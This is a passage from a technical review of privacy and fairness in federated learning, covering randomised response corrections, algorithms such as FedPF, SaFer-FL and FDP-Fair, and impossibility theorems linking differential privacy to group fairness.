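Hamman and Dutta calculated the highest accuracy possible under limits on global and local disparity. Where redundant disparity dominated, tightening the global limit lowered accuracy, while tightening the local limit had little effect. Where masked disparity dominated, accuracy fell mainly because of the local limit. Finding out which case applies requires counts of sex and outcome at every client, which reveal more than the overall totals.

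Local fairness can still leave a large gap between groups. Ali and colleagues divided intensive-care records among 30 simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict deaths. With ordinary training, the rates of positive predictions for white and non-white patients differed by 23.1 percentage points. When each hospital enforced fairness only on its own patients, the gap was still 14.2 points.

### Randomised response and its correction

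One way to collect sensitive attributes privately is randomised response, the simplest of the methods that Arcolezi and colleagues tested. For a yes-or-no attribute, each person reports the true value with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite value otherwise. The people who report "man" are then a mixture of men and women, so the two reported groups look more alike than the real ones. With equal numbers of men and women,

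measured gap = (2p − 1) × true gap

The table assumes that a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women.

| | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a true report | 100% | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| Approval rate, reported men | 60% | 54.6% | 50.5% |
| Approval rate, reported women | 40% | 45.4% | 49.5% |
| Measured gap, in points | 20 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Data needed for equal precision | 1× | about 4.7× | about 400× |

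Because p is public, an auditor can divide the measured gap by 2p − 1 and recover the 20-point gap on average. Without this correction, the last column would make the model look nearly fair. The correction removes the bias but multiplies the variance by 1/(2p − 1)², which is about 4.7 at ε = 1 and about 400 at ε = 0.1.

With 10,000 people, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 1 point without privacy, 2 points at ε = 1 and 20 points at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the auditor could hardly tell a 20-point gap from none, but with four million people the standard error would be back to 1 point. More data can therefore make up for the precision lost to privacy. A nationwide bank might have enough customers, but a consortium of small clinics probably wouldn't have enough patients.

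Unfairness is harder to measure for small minorities. If one group makes up 10% of the population and ε is 1, only 23% of those who report belonging to it actually do, and a true gap of 20 points appears as 3.9 points. The correction then also needs the group's true size, which the auditor can estimate from the same noisy reports. In federated learning, group proportions differ between clients, so using a single correction factor for all clients would give wrong local gaps.

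### Whether the tension is unavoidable

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *Accurate Target Privacy Preserving Federated Learning Balancing Fairness and Utility*, they argue that stronger privacy fundamentally limits how well a system can detect and correct bias, and that the tension between privacy and fairness is unavoidable. Their algorithm, FedPF, trains a model under a fairness constraint while hiding sensitive attributes with randomised response.

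FedPF treats training as a game. The clients try to make the model accurate, and the server, acting as an auditor, penalises unfairness. For client i, the two sides contest the quantity

error + λᵢ · (Gᵢ − ε_f)

Here Gᵢ is the gap between groups on the client's data, ε_f is the largest gap allowed and λᵢ is the penalty. Clients try to lower this quantity and the server tries to raise it. Each round has four steps:

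1. The server sends out the current model and the penalties.
2. Each client randomises the sensitive attribute in its records, with a privacy budget ε_p.
3. The client converts the penalty into a cost for each decision and trains on those costs. If the model favours men, approving a man becomes more expensive and approving a woman becomes cheaper.
4. The server averages the clients' models. It raises the penalties of clients whose gap exceeds ε_f and lowers the others.

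FedPF does not divide the measured gap by 2p − 1, so its limit applies to a measured gap smaller than the true one. With equal groups and ε_p = 1, a limit of 10 points on the measured gap allows a true gap of about 22 points. With ε_p = 0.1, the measured gap cannot exceed 5 points, so even a model that approved every man and no woman would pass. Part of the tension therefore comes from leaving out a simple correction. At ε_p = 1, a limit of 4.6 points on the measured gap would hold the true gap to 10.

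The main theorem bounds the error of FedPF's model by that of the best model that meets the same privacy and fairness requirements:

FedPF's error ≤ best possible error + O(B² · ε_f⁴ · T^(3/2) · H / ε_p²) + generalisation error

B is the largest penalty allowed, T is the number of rounds, and H stands for logarithmic terms. Sun and colleagues take the middle term as proof that privacy and fairness conflict, because that term grows as ε_p shrinks.

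Proving that privacy necessarily adds error requires a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. An upper bound only guarantees that the error is no worse than a certain amount, which would remain true even if privacy added no error.

This bound also moves in the wrong direction. A larger ε_f means a looser fairness rule, yet raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the middle term 10,000 times larger. Taken literally, this implies that strict fairness barely reduces accuracy and lax fairness reduces it a lot, whereas Sun and colleagues conclude that excessive strictness harms accuracy. The middle term also does not depend on the number of records, although the correction for randomised response becomes more precise with more data. It is also far too large to be informative. With B = 1, a limit of 0.1, ε_p = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 200 rounds, it is about 2,000 before any hidden constant, but an error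 rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem further assumes that clients' data are IID, in which case local and global fairness coincide.

By a second theorem, randomising the attribute can distort a group's measured rate by at most the distance between the true group and the reported one. At ε = 1 with equal groups, that distance is at most 27 points. In the loan example, the men's rate moved by 5.4 points. This is also an upper limit, so it does not show that the distortion is unavoidable.

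The experiments used five clients, 200 rounds and a small neural network on three datasets: 45,221 census records, 30,000 bank customers and 11,750 criminal records. The sensitive attribute was age in the first two and sex in the third. With a fairness limit of 0.01, the gap between groups fell by 38.9%, 42.9% and 29.4% compared with training without a limit. The researchers obtained these headline results with privacy switched off, so the results show that the fairness penalty works but give no evidence about whether fairness conflicts with privacy.

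In a separate test without a fairness limit, the model's loss fell as ε_p rose from 0.01 to 100. With a limit of 0.1, the loss fell and then rose, so it was lowest at an intermediate level of privacy. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to generalisation error, but the generalisation term in their bound does not contain ε_p. More likely, the noise had kept the measured gap too small for the fairness limit to take effect. With equal groups, the measured gap can't exceed 0.1 until ε_p passes about 0.2. Above that value, the limit begins to constrain the model and the loss can rise.

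The stated budget may also understate the privacy loss, because the published algorithm randomises each attribute again whenever a client trains on that record. Over 200 rounds, the total loss could reach 200 times ε_p. A client could avoid this by randomising each attribute once and reusing the result. FedPF also adds no noise to the models that clients upload, so the budget covers only the attribute.

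### Correcting the finished model

Noise can be far less harmful when clients add it to totals instead of to each person's answer. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, by Duan, Xu and colleagues, does this as part of a method that leaves training alone and corrects the model's decisions afterwards:

1. Clients train a model with FedAvg.
2. Each client calculates how often each combination of group, true outcome and prediction occurs in its data, and sends these frequencies to the server.
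3. The server finds the decision rates for each group at each client that give the highest accuracy, subject to one limit on the global gap and one on each client's local gap. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
4. Each client reaches its target rates by keeping the model's answer with some probability and otherwise giving a fixed answer.

For the two banks above, solving such a programme gives the 12% and 20% error rates. If bank 1 has to raise its approval rate from 30% to 50%, it keeps the model's answer for a random five in seven applicants and approves the rest. Two identical applicants can then get different decisions, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure.

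Duan and colleagues call the result the minimum cost of fairness. In practice the programme covers a simplified set of decision rules, so the true minimum could be lower. The table gives the local gap, the global gap and accuracy on three datasets, with gaps in percentage points.

| Task | FedAvg | Global limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex (2 clients) | 28.7 / 22.6 / 84.5% | 15.5 / 0.3 / 81.0% | 3.9 / 0.3 / 81.0% |
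| Public health insurance, by race (50 US states) | 10.3 / 6.2 / 77.8% | 16.3 / 0.1 / 76.6% | 4.1 / 0.1 / 76.4% |
| Skin lesions, by sex (5 age-based clients) | 42.1 / 19.8 / 75.4% | 24.1 / 4.8 / 74.9% | 11.3 / 5.6 / 69.4% |

On the insurance data, enforcing global fairness alone made the average local gap wider than under FedAvg. Adding the local limit lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the skin images but did not lower it on the income data. When the researchers made the share of women differ more between clients in the skin data, cutting both gaps from 30 to 5 points reduced accuracy by 8.1% of its initial value, up from 5.5%.

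To test privacy, they added noise to the frequencies that clients send. On the income data, the noise changes a count by about 1/ε people on average, or 20 people at ε = 0.05.

| ε | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.019 | 0.015 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 81.5% |
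| FedAvg, no correction | 0.287 | 0.215 | 84.8% |

Stronger privacy weakened the correction, and the local gap rose from 0.019 to 0.076, about a quarter of the gap under FedAvg. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 82% as privacy was strengthened, so the loss of about three points compared with FedAvg came from the fairness correction, not from privacy. This result comes from one dataset with two clients, but it is direct evidence that a system can measure and correct group unfairness under a very strict ε for the fairness statistics.

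Adding noise to a client's totals works because the noise is small compared with the totals. If a client with 10,000 people adds noise to its count of men at ε = 1, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. If the same people use randomised response at the same ε and the client corrects for it, the standard deviation is about 96. Adding noise to the total requires the client to know everyone's true attribute, which is reasonable for a bank or a hospital. Phones hold only one person's data each, so they can get close to the smaller error only if each adds a share of the noise and the results are summed under secure aggregation.

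Small clients fare worse because an error of 20 people is 5% of a client with 400 records but only 0.05% of one with 40,000. The privacy guarantee is also narrower than the table suggests. It is record-level, because Duan and colleagues calibrate the noise to hide a single record, although they describe it as client-level. They add no noise to the model, so ε does not limit what an attacker can learn from it.

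### Checking fairness under encryption

Clients can also keep their fairness statistics encrypted. FairFed, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, weights each client by how fair the model is on its data, so the server needs a fairness score from every client. *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, 2025) shows that such scores help attackers. In its membership inference attack, the attacker trains imitation models on artificial data to learn how a model treats records it was trained on. The fairness score helps the attacker make the imitations more like the real model. With unbalanced data, this improved the attack's accuracy by around 20% over earlier attacks. Studies cited in the paper also found privacy attacks about 20% more successful against minority groups, whom fairness scores are meant to help.

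Their remedy is homomorphic encryption. Clients encrypt both their updates and their fairness scores, and the server computes the weights and the weighted sum without seeing either. Several clients have to cooperate to decrypt the result. For models of up to two million parameters, the encryption added only 5% to the computing time. The decrypted model still reaches the clients in every round, so they can attack it as they could any other model.

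Bendoukha and colleagues argue that this exposure is limited too, because their encryption scheme introduces small random errors that provide differential privacy with no further drawback. But by the standard formula, ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ requires noise with a standard deviation 4.8 times the largest effect that one record can have. Errors that large would affect accuracy as much as deliberate noise does, and smaller errors would give a weaker guarantee.

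In *Privacy-preserving and fairness-aware secure aggregation in federated learning*, El Bacha, Akram and colleagues (2026) propose SaFer-FL, which requires less information. Before training, each client counts its records in four categories defined by sex and outcome, and secure aggregation reveals only the totals to the server. The server then gives each category a weight inversely proportional to its size. If the totals for the two outcomes are 40 and 20 for men and 10 and 30 for women, the weights are 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and 0.83, and each category counts as much as 25 records. In the weighted data, sex no longer predicts the outcome.

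Clients also report which group they belong to, and the server uses the group totals to rescale all four weights by a common factor. But each client divides its weighted loss by the sum of its weights, so the factor cancels out. SaFer-FL could therefore drop this report and reduce the amount of sensitive data it collects without changing the model.

El Bacha and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from 75 users and on criminal records divided among 20 clients. The fairness gap below is the average of the differences between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates.

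| Method | Films: accuracy | Films: gap | Criminal records: accuracy | Criminal records: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.4% | 0.141 | 70.8% | 0.076 |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0% | 0.014 | 70.4% | 0.018 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 10 | 61.2% | 0.032 | 69.4% | 0.023 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 5 | 59.8% | 0.038 | 68.8% | 0.018 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 0.042 | 68.0% | 0.043 |

Without noise, the method removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. With noise, the gap stayed below FedAvg's, although it did not change steadily with ε. But the algorithm adds noise calibrated to the given ε in each of 300 rounds, and the paper doesn't explain how the privacy losses add up across rounds, so the overall guarantee could be much weaker than the table suggests.

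The noise also covers only the model updates, so the server learns the exact totals for the four categories. One set of totals from 75 people reveals little about any of them, but if the server repeated the count with one person missing, it could subtract one set from the other and learn that person's sex. SaFer-FL avoids this by counting only once, as long as the server follows the protocol. The design also assumes that all clients are honest and that a trusted party hands out the keys.

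Ali and colleagues also try to make the fairness check verifiable. In their system, CryptoFair-FL, each institution counts its positive and negative predictions for each group, adds noise to the counts and encrypts them. The server adds up the encrypted counts, a set number of institutions decrypt the totals together, and anyone can then compute the gap. The system uses the gap to adjust the model during training. On the intensive-care records, it cut the gap from 23.1 points to 3.1, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%. Each check took about 44 seconds with 30 hospitals and about three minutes with 100.

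The noise has little effect on the check because the totals are so large. If 30 hospitals each add noise at ε = 0.5, the error in a total has a standard deviation of about 15 patients, in a dataset with more than 500,000 admissions. Ali and colleagues also give a minimum ε for checking a gap to within a tolerance τ:

ε ≥ 2 / (τ · size of the smaller group)

For a tolerance of 5 points, this gives 0.04 with 1,000 people in the smaller group and 0.8 with 50. The proof covers only tolerances so tight that a single person could exceed them, so the formula is at best a rule of thumb for larger tolerances. It has the right form for noisy counts, because the noise affects a rate less as the group grows.

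Publishing the fairness gap after every round is risky without noise. In their tests, an attack using the fairness figures guessed a protected attribute correctly 81.4% of the time, and the defences cut this to 48.7%, no better than chance. However, their formula understates the total privacy loss because it divides by the number of institutions n, although independent noise from n sources grows only in proportion to √n. With 30 hospitals, the true ε would be at least five times the stated one. The proof also covers only the noise on the counts, and the finished model remains open to attack.

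Calling the system "verifiable" overstates what it can check. Each institution attaches a range proof, a cryptographic proof that its count lies between zero and its number of records. This stops a hospital with 1,000 patients from reporting 5,000 or a negative number, but not from reporting 400 when the true count is 100. A dishonest hospital could therefore still make an unfair model pass the check.

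## What has been proved impossible

Only a proof of a lower bound can show that privacy and fairness must conflict, because a better algorithm might remove a conflict found in every algorithm tested so far. The experimental results also disagree, and Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues note in their survey, *Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, that some studies find a trade-off between the two aims while others find them aligned.

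A lower bound shows that for every algorithm, there are data on which its error is at least a certain amount. An upper bound, such as FedPF's guarantee, shows that a conflict can't be large if the bound itself is small.

Some proofs of unfairness apply to many problems but only one way of protecting privacy. In *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck, 2021), an agency adds random noise to census counts and uses the noisy counts to allocate benefits. Suppose a district gets a benefit if at least 100 people there are eligible. With standard noise at ε = 0.1, a district with 110 eligible people wrongly loses the benefit 18% of the time, while a district with 1,000 almost never does. The paper proves that such threshold rules, and several rules for dividing up funds, treat places unequally under noise. Rules that pay a fixed sum per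 eligible person don't have this problem. The proofs assume that the agency adds unbiased noise to the counts, so they don't rule out a different private method that treats every district alike.

### Guaranteed fairness under pure differential privacy

*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) gave an early impossibility result. It showed that, in some cases, a differentially private algorithm cannot give two groups exactly equal false-positive rates and exactly equal false-negative rates, even if it knows the whole distribution of the data.

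Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proves a stronger result, which also appears in the thesis *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2020). If an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) for any finite ε, and always outputs a model that is at least approximately fair, then it can only output constant models, which give everyone the same answer. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. If 70% of applicants would repay a loan, the best constant model approves everybody and is right 70% of the time, which researchers call trivial accuracy.

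The proof has two steps. For a model h and two neighbouring datasets D and D′, pure differential privacy requires

Pr[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = h]

If training on D′ can never produce h, the right-hand side is zero, so training on D can never produce h either. Changing one record at a time turns any dataset into any other, so if training can produce a model from one dataset, it can produce that model from any dataset.

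An algorithm that always outputs a fair model can therefore only output models that are fair on every possible dataset, and no useful model meets that condition. For example, suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than €30,000. In one possible dataset, every woman earns €20,000 and nearly all of them repay their loans, while every man earns €40,000 and nearly all of them default. The model would approve every man and no woman there. Agarwal shows that such a dataset exists for any model that doesn't give everyone the same decision.

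A "possible" outcome can be extremely unlikely. With 100 training records and ε = 1, a model that training is certain to produce on one dataset must have a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, on any other. An algorithm that produces an unfair model even this rarely fails the theorem's fairness requirement. The proof breaks if any of its three premises is relaxed: δ is exactly zero, fairness holds with certainty, and the algorithm must work on any data.

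The chain-of-datasets argument fails when δ is positive. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, differential privacy allows the probability of a model to rise from 0 to 1 when 23 records change, so two similar datasets can produce entirely different models. Agarwal cites earlier work with two learning algorithms that combine a positive δ with equalised odds. The theorem doesn't apply to Google's private Gboard models, because their δ is positive.

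Alongside their impossibility result, Cummings and colleagues show that a private algorithm can learn accurately and be approximately fair with high probability, and they give an efficient algorithm that does this. Agarwal leaves open what happens when the algorithm receives only reasonably well-behaved data.

Agarwal also found a gap in the proof by Cummings and colleagues. They make a small change to the data that is meant to turn a fair model into an unfair one. By Agarwal's calculation, the model still approves every qualified person in both groups after the change, so it remains fair. The conclusion still holds, because Agarwal proves it with a different construction.

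### Fairness alone can force trivial accuracy

*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) shows that on some data, exact equal opportunity alone forces trivial accuracy, even without a privacy requirement. The following numbers come from one of the paper's examples, with loan applicants added as an illustration.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Would repay |
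|---|---|---|
| Group A, short credit history | 37.5% | 45% |
| Group A, long credit history | 12.5% | 75% |
| Group B, short credit history | 25% | 75% |
| Group B, long credit history | 25% | 80% |

Approving everybody is right 65% of the time. Rejecting the applicants in the top row raises accuracy to 68.75%, since most of them would default. But 64% of the people in group A who would repay are in that row, so the model now approves only 36% of group A's good customers and all of group B's. Equal opportunity would require it to reject 64% of group B's good customers too, and accuracy would fall to about 52%. Rejecting only some of the top row doesn't help, because the matching rejections in group B lose at least four times as much accuracy as is gained in group A. The most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity therefore approves everybody. Even if the two groups' approval rates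 for good customers could differ by five points, accuracy could rise only to 65.3%.

The conflict arises because the available information leaves the outcome uncertain. If credit history and group determined whether each person would repay, a perfectly accurate model would also satisfy equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues also prove that a fair model can exceed trivial accuracy whenever each group contains some people who are more likely than not to repay and some who are more likely than not to default. For example, if the best constant model rejects everybody, approving a small random fraction of the likely repayers in each group raises accuracy, and the fractions can be chosen so that people who would repay are approved at the same rate in every group. In the table, group B contains no likely defaulters, so the guarantee does not apply.

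A later version, *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2023), gives the exact conditions under which fairness forces trivial accuracy. It also gives an algorithm for computing the best accuracy at each level of unfairness, and includes an example built from a variant of the Adult census dataset.

Both versions present the result as a strengthening of the earlier theorems because it does not require privacy. It is weaker in other respects, since it applies only to certain data and to exact equal opportunity, whereas Agarwal's theorem also covers approximate fairness and other definitions. Pinzón and colleagues credit Agarwal with finding the gap in the 2019 proof and agree that the conclusion holds. But their summary of the earlier work leaves out the condition that δ is zero, so a reader could conclude that no differentially private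 system can be both fair and accurate, which nobody has proved.

### Data with many rare groups

In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) try to avoid the weaknesses of these theorems. They allow a positive δ and measure unfairness on average, as the model's error on rare kinds of example minus its overall error.

In their model, the data have a long tail. A few kinds of example are common, and a very large number, N, are rare. The rare kinds together make up a share p of the data, so each has probability p/N. The number of rare kinds grows in proportion to the dataset, so each kind stays rare however much data there is. The correct answer for each kind is independent of the others, so learning about one kind doesn't help a model with another.

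If a fraction p of the population is rare examples, spread evenly over N kinds, a dataset of m examples contains on average m·p/N examples of each rare kind. When p is 20% and there are as many rare kinds as examples in the dataset, that average is 0.2, so about 82% of the rare kinds never appear in the training data, 16% appear once and 2% appear more often.

Sanyal and colleagues' main theorem concerns algorithms with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on kinds they have seen more than once. They prove that, for these algorithms, there are long-tailed data on which the overall error is at most 2.5% but the error on rare kinds is at least 50 percentage points higher. This is possible because rare kinds make up little of the data. If they are 4% of the data and the model gets 55% of them wrong but makes no other mistakes, the overall error is 2.2%.

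The reason is that a private model can't rely heavily on a handful of records. If a kind appears ℓ times and someone changes the answer in all ℓ records, the probability of any prediction can change by a factor of at most e^(ℓε), apart from δ. If that factor is 2 and two answers are equally likely beforehand, a model can be right at most two-thirds of the time. Allowing for δ, the paper proves an error of more than one in six. At ε = 0.1 and a typical δ, this bound applies to kinds that appear fewer than six times. At ε = 1 it applies to none, so this step of the argument only matters when privacy is strict.

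For example, a simple algorithm flips each yes-or-no label with probability 47.5%, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes the majority answer for each kind. It is wrong at most 5% of the time on kinds that appear more than 6,000 times, but does little better than a coin toss on kinds that appear only once or twice.

However, the theorems describe how unfair a private model must be, not how much unfairness privacy adds. In the example with 82% of rare kinds missing from the training data, even a model without privacy has to guess on those, so it gets about 41% of the rare kinds wrong. The label-flipping algorithm gets about 50% wrong, so privacy causes about nine points of the error and missing data causes the rest.

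A more general theorem allows some mistakes on common kinds. Its lower bound on the gap grows as ε falls or as the number of rare kinds per training example rises. With two equally likely answers and p = 20%, the bound can't exceed 13 points.

Strict enough privacy can make a private model fair again, but at a lower overall accuracy, because the model fails on common kinds too and everyone gets similarly poor results. With 100,000 records, p = 20%, and the constant that sets how common the common kinds are equal to ten, the theorem requires an ε of about 0.00008. Even then, the highest possible gap in the two-answer case falls only from 80 points to about 67, so the proof alone doesn't show that the model becomes fair.

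Sanyal and colleagues trained neural networks on the CIFAR-10 photos and on celebrity faces, and random forests on the records of 21,000 law students. On CIFAR-10, the law records and a synthetic dataset, very strict privacy gave inaccurate models with small gaps. Once privacy was loose enough for good overall accuracy (at least 75% or 80%, depending on the data), stricter privacy meant a larger gap. On the faces, accuracy was high at every privacy level tested, and the gap shrank steadily as privacy was loosened.

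But rarity alone doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers used a different set of 11 attributes to divide the faces into small groups of similar sizes, private training did not produce the same large gap. The theorems assume that a model can learn nothing about a rare kind from the others, but in real data it often can.

### A limit for clients with unique data

The definition of differential privacy also gives a limit for federated learning directly, without assumptions about the rest of the data. Suppose one phone's owner often types a phrase that nobody else uses. If training without that phone produces a model that completes the phrase correctly 10% of the time, then with client-level ε = 1 and the phone included,

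Pr[correct] ≤ e¹ × 10% + δ ≈ 27% + δ

The limit applies to every algorithm that releases a shared model, including those that give more weight to clients with high loss, such as q-FFL and agnostic training. It also applies to average accuracy. If a client's data consist entirely of such patterns, and a model trained without the client would get 10% of them right, joining can raise the client's expected accuracy to at most about 27%.

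The limit weakens quickly when several clients share the pattern. Removing three clients takes three steps, each of which can change the probability of a right guess by up to a factor of e. The inequality then gives e³ × 10%, or about 200%, so it sets no limit. But the definition also prevents the probability of a wrong guess from falling by more than a factor of e per client. With one client, the model is right at most 27.2% of the time, so it is wrong at least 72.8% of the time. A second client can lower that minimum to 26.8%, and a third can lower it to 9.9%. With three clients, the model can therefore be right at most about 90.1% of the time.

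The table applies both limits one client at a time. It gives the highest chance of a correct answer that the definition allows, assuming that δ is zero and that the chance is 10% without the clients.

| Client-level ε | One client has the pattern | Three clients | Ten clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 13.5% | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 44.8% | 98.3% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 90.1% | over 99.9% |

These are upper bounds, and a real algorithm may fall far below them. In private FedAvg with z = 1, for example, the signal from three similar clients in a round is only three times the noise, so the model may learn little from them.

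The limit also matters less when other clients' data already help. If the model would be right 70% of the time without a client's data, it can be right at most 89% of the time with that data at ε = 1. Under record-level privacy, the limit practically disappears for a hospital with hundreds of patients who share an unusual pattern, but it still applies to a single patient with a unique condition.

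When a client's data are unique, no shared model can combine strong client-level privacy with high accuracy for that client. Ordinary training could learn the unique data, so its model may be more accurate and fairer than a private one. But it is also less private, so neither model is better on all three measures.

The limit does not apply to a personal model that stays on the phone, because differential privacy restricts only what other people see. The phone can train its own copy on the phrase without noise and complete it correctly every time. This works only for patterns the phone can learn from its own data, and only if neither the personal model nor its predictions leave the phone.

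### How much privacy can change group fairness

In *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove an upper bound on how much a private model's group fairness can differ, in either direction, from that of the best non-private model.

If two models have nearly the same parameters, they disagree only on people near the boundary between one answer and another. Accuracy within each group then changes little, and so do measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds. The noise needed for privacy moves the parameters less as the number of records grows. Putting these together gives a bound of the form

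change in fairness ≤ χ · B · √d / (n · ε)

Here n is the number of records and d is the number of parameters. The factor χ is small if the model is confident about most people in each group, and B combines other constants, including one that depends on δ.

At ε = 1 the bound can be tight enough to be useful. For a model trained on 182,339 celebrity photos, it limits the change in the equal-opportunity measure to 10.4 percentage points and the change in accuracy to 4.9 points, with 99% probability. With 1,498,050 census records, the limits are 0.17 and 0.13 points. In tests on 100 private models for each setting, the actual changes were smaller than these limits. But with a tenth as many photos, the equal-opportunity limit would be about ten times larger, at more than 100 points, and would rule nothing out. Mangold and colleagues find that the guarantees become meaningful from about 100,000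 records.

The bound assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single best model. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. Mangold and colleagues also use pooled data and record-level privacy. With client-level privacy and equally weighted clients, the number of clients would replace the number of records in the bound, so a consortium of ten hospitals would get no useful guarantee. The bound also only compares a private model with an ordinary one, so a private model can stay within it and still be very unfair if the ordinary model is.

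This doesn't contradict the theorem about long-tailed data. Mangold and colleagues' bound is useful when the number of parameters stays modest and the model is confident about each group. In Sanyal and colleagues' setting, new rare kinds keep arriving as the data grow, and a model can't be confident about a kind it has seen once. A bank comparing men and women among a million customers is much closer to Mangold's setting, while a keyboard serving people who type many different rare languages is closer to Sanyal's.

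Mangold and colleagues argue that the earlier impossibility results usually cover unrealistic cases. This is a fair criticism of Agarwal's theorem, which assumes that an algorithm must never produce an unfair model, even with a tiny probability. It is less convincing for the results on long tails, which appear in many real datasets, or for the unique-client limit, which needs only one person with unusual data.

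### What the "no free lunch" theorems cover

Two theorems from 2022 have names that seem to settle whether one algorithm can be best at everything. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, relate privacy to utility, which usually means accuracy. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) adds efficiency, measured by the cost of communication or training. Its main inequality has the form

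L + a · U + b · E ≥ L₀

L measures how much an attacker's beliefs about the private data change after seeing the protected messages. U is the loss of utility, E is the extra cost, and L₀ is the value of L without protection. The weights a and b depend on the problem. If L₀ is positive, L, U and E can't all be close to zero.

The result assumes that protection usually moves the model away from the near-best parameters, which reduces utility, and that protected messages usually require more communication. Much of the conclusion follows directly from these assumptions, which don't always hold. In the 2022 analysis itself, homomorphic encryption and secret sharing (splitting a value into pieces that reveal nothing on their own) cause no loss of utility. Against an attacker who sees only the encrypted messages, privacy therefore doesn't conflict with accuracy, though encryption still increases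 communication.

The inequality may also require only a very small loss of utility. The weight a grows with the largest factor by which a message can change the attacker's beliefs. If that factor is 10, "near-best" means within 0.01 of the highest utility, and the remaining factor in the formula is 1, then a is about 1,200. With L₀ = 0.4 and no extra cost, removing all leakage would then require a utility loss of only about 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points if utility is accuracy.

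L also differs from the ε of differential privacy. It depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, and the analysis leaves out attacks that combine information from several rounds. A small L therefore doesn't guarantee differential privacy.

Neither theorem has a term for fairness. The utility of the shared model is an average over clients, so a system could reach the best balance the inequality allows and still give one client 95% accuracy and another 50%.

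## How the amount of data changes the size of the trade-off

FDP-Fair, an algorithm published in 2026 for data held by many clients, has an error bound with terms for both privacy and fairness between groups. The bound shows how much error each requirement adds and how quickly that error shrinks as clients gather more data.

In its simplest form, the bound covers S clients with N records each, all from the same distribution. Each record contains a person's features, a yes-or-no outcome and which of two groups the person belongs to. Everything a client sends out must satisfy record-level differential privacy with budget ε, so clients don't have to trust the server or each other. The demographic-parity gap between the two groups should not exceed α.

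### How FDP-Fair finds its thresholds

Suppose a lender knew every applicant's exact chance of repaying. With no cap on disparity, the most accurate rule would be to approve everyone whose chance is at least 50%. With a cap, the most accurate rule raises the threshold for the favoured group and lowers it for the other:

favoured group: approve if the chance is at least 1/2 + τ/(2π₁)
other group: approve if the chance is at least 1/2 − τ/(2π₀)

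Here π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and τ controls how far both thresholds move. If the favoured group makes up 30% of applicants and τ is 0.06, its threshold is 60% and the other group's is about 46%. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each rejection in that group changes its approval rate more. The best τ is the one closest to zero that brings the gap under the cap.

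FDP-Fair estimates the chances and then τ, using a different half of each client's records for each step.

1. Each client estimates the chance of a positive outcome for every combination of features and group, by averaging over people with similar features. It adds random noise and sends the result to the server, which combines the clients' estimates. Clients with more records or a looser privacy budget count for more.
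2. Each client works out, for each record in its other half, the value of τ at which the decision would flip. With two equally large groups, a member of the favoured group with a 58% chance flips at τ = 0.08. The client sorts these values into narrow bins and sends noisy counts for each group. The server uses the counts to estimate the gap at many values of τ.

Noise builds up in the second step because the server adds many counts. With 1,024 bins, counting the people above some value of τ could mean adding as many as 1,024 noisy counts. Clients therefore also send noisy totals for pairs of bins, groups of four, groups of eight and so on, in a structure called a binary tree. The server then needs at most ten counts for any τ. Each record now appears in ten counts, so each count needs ten times the noise variance. But the variance of the sum is at most 100 units instead of 1,024, which makes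 its standard deviation about a third as large.

The true gap never increases as τ rises. Noise can break this pattern in the estimated curve, so the server first adjusts the curve to restore it. It then chooses the τ closest to zero at which the estimated gap is within a small tolerance of α.

A simpler version, CDP-Fair, works when one trusted party holds all the data. It adds one random number to the whole curve, which shifts it up or down, and finds where the shifted curve meets the cap. One random number is enough because the algorithm publishes only the chosen τ.

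### Four sources of extra error

The bound compares FDP-Fair with the most accurate classifier that satisfies the cap. Breaking the cap can raise accuracy, so the error measure adds a penalty for any gap above α. Up to constants and logarithms, the extra error is at most the sum of four terms:

| Source of error | Size of the term |
|---|---|
| Classification | (SN)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) |
| Private classification | (SN²ε²)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+2d)) |
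| Fairness | (SN)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) |
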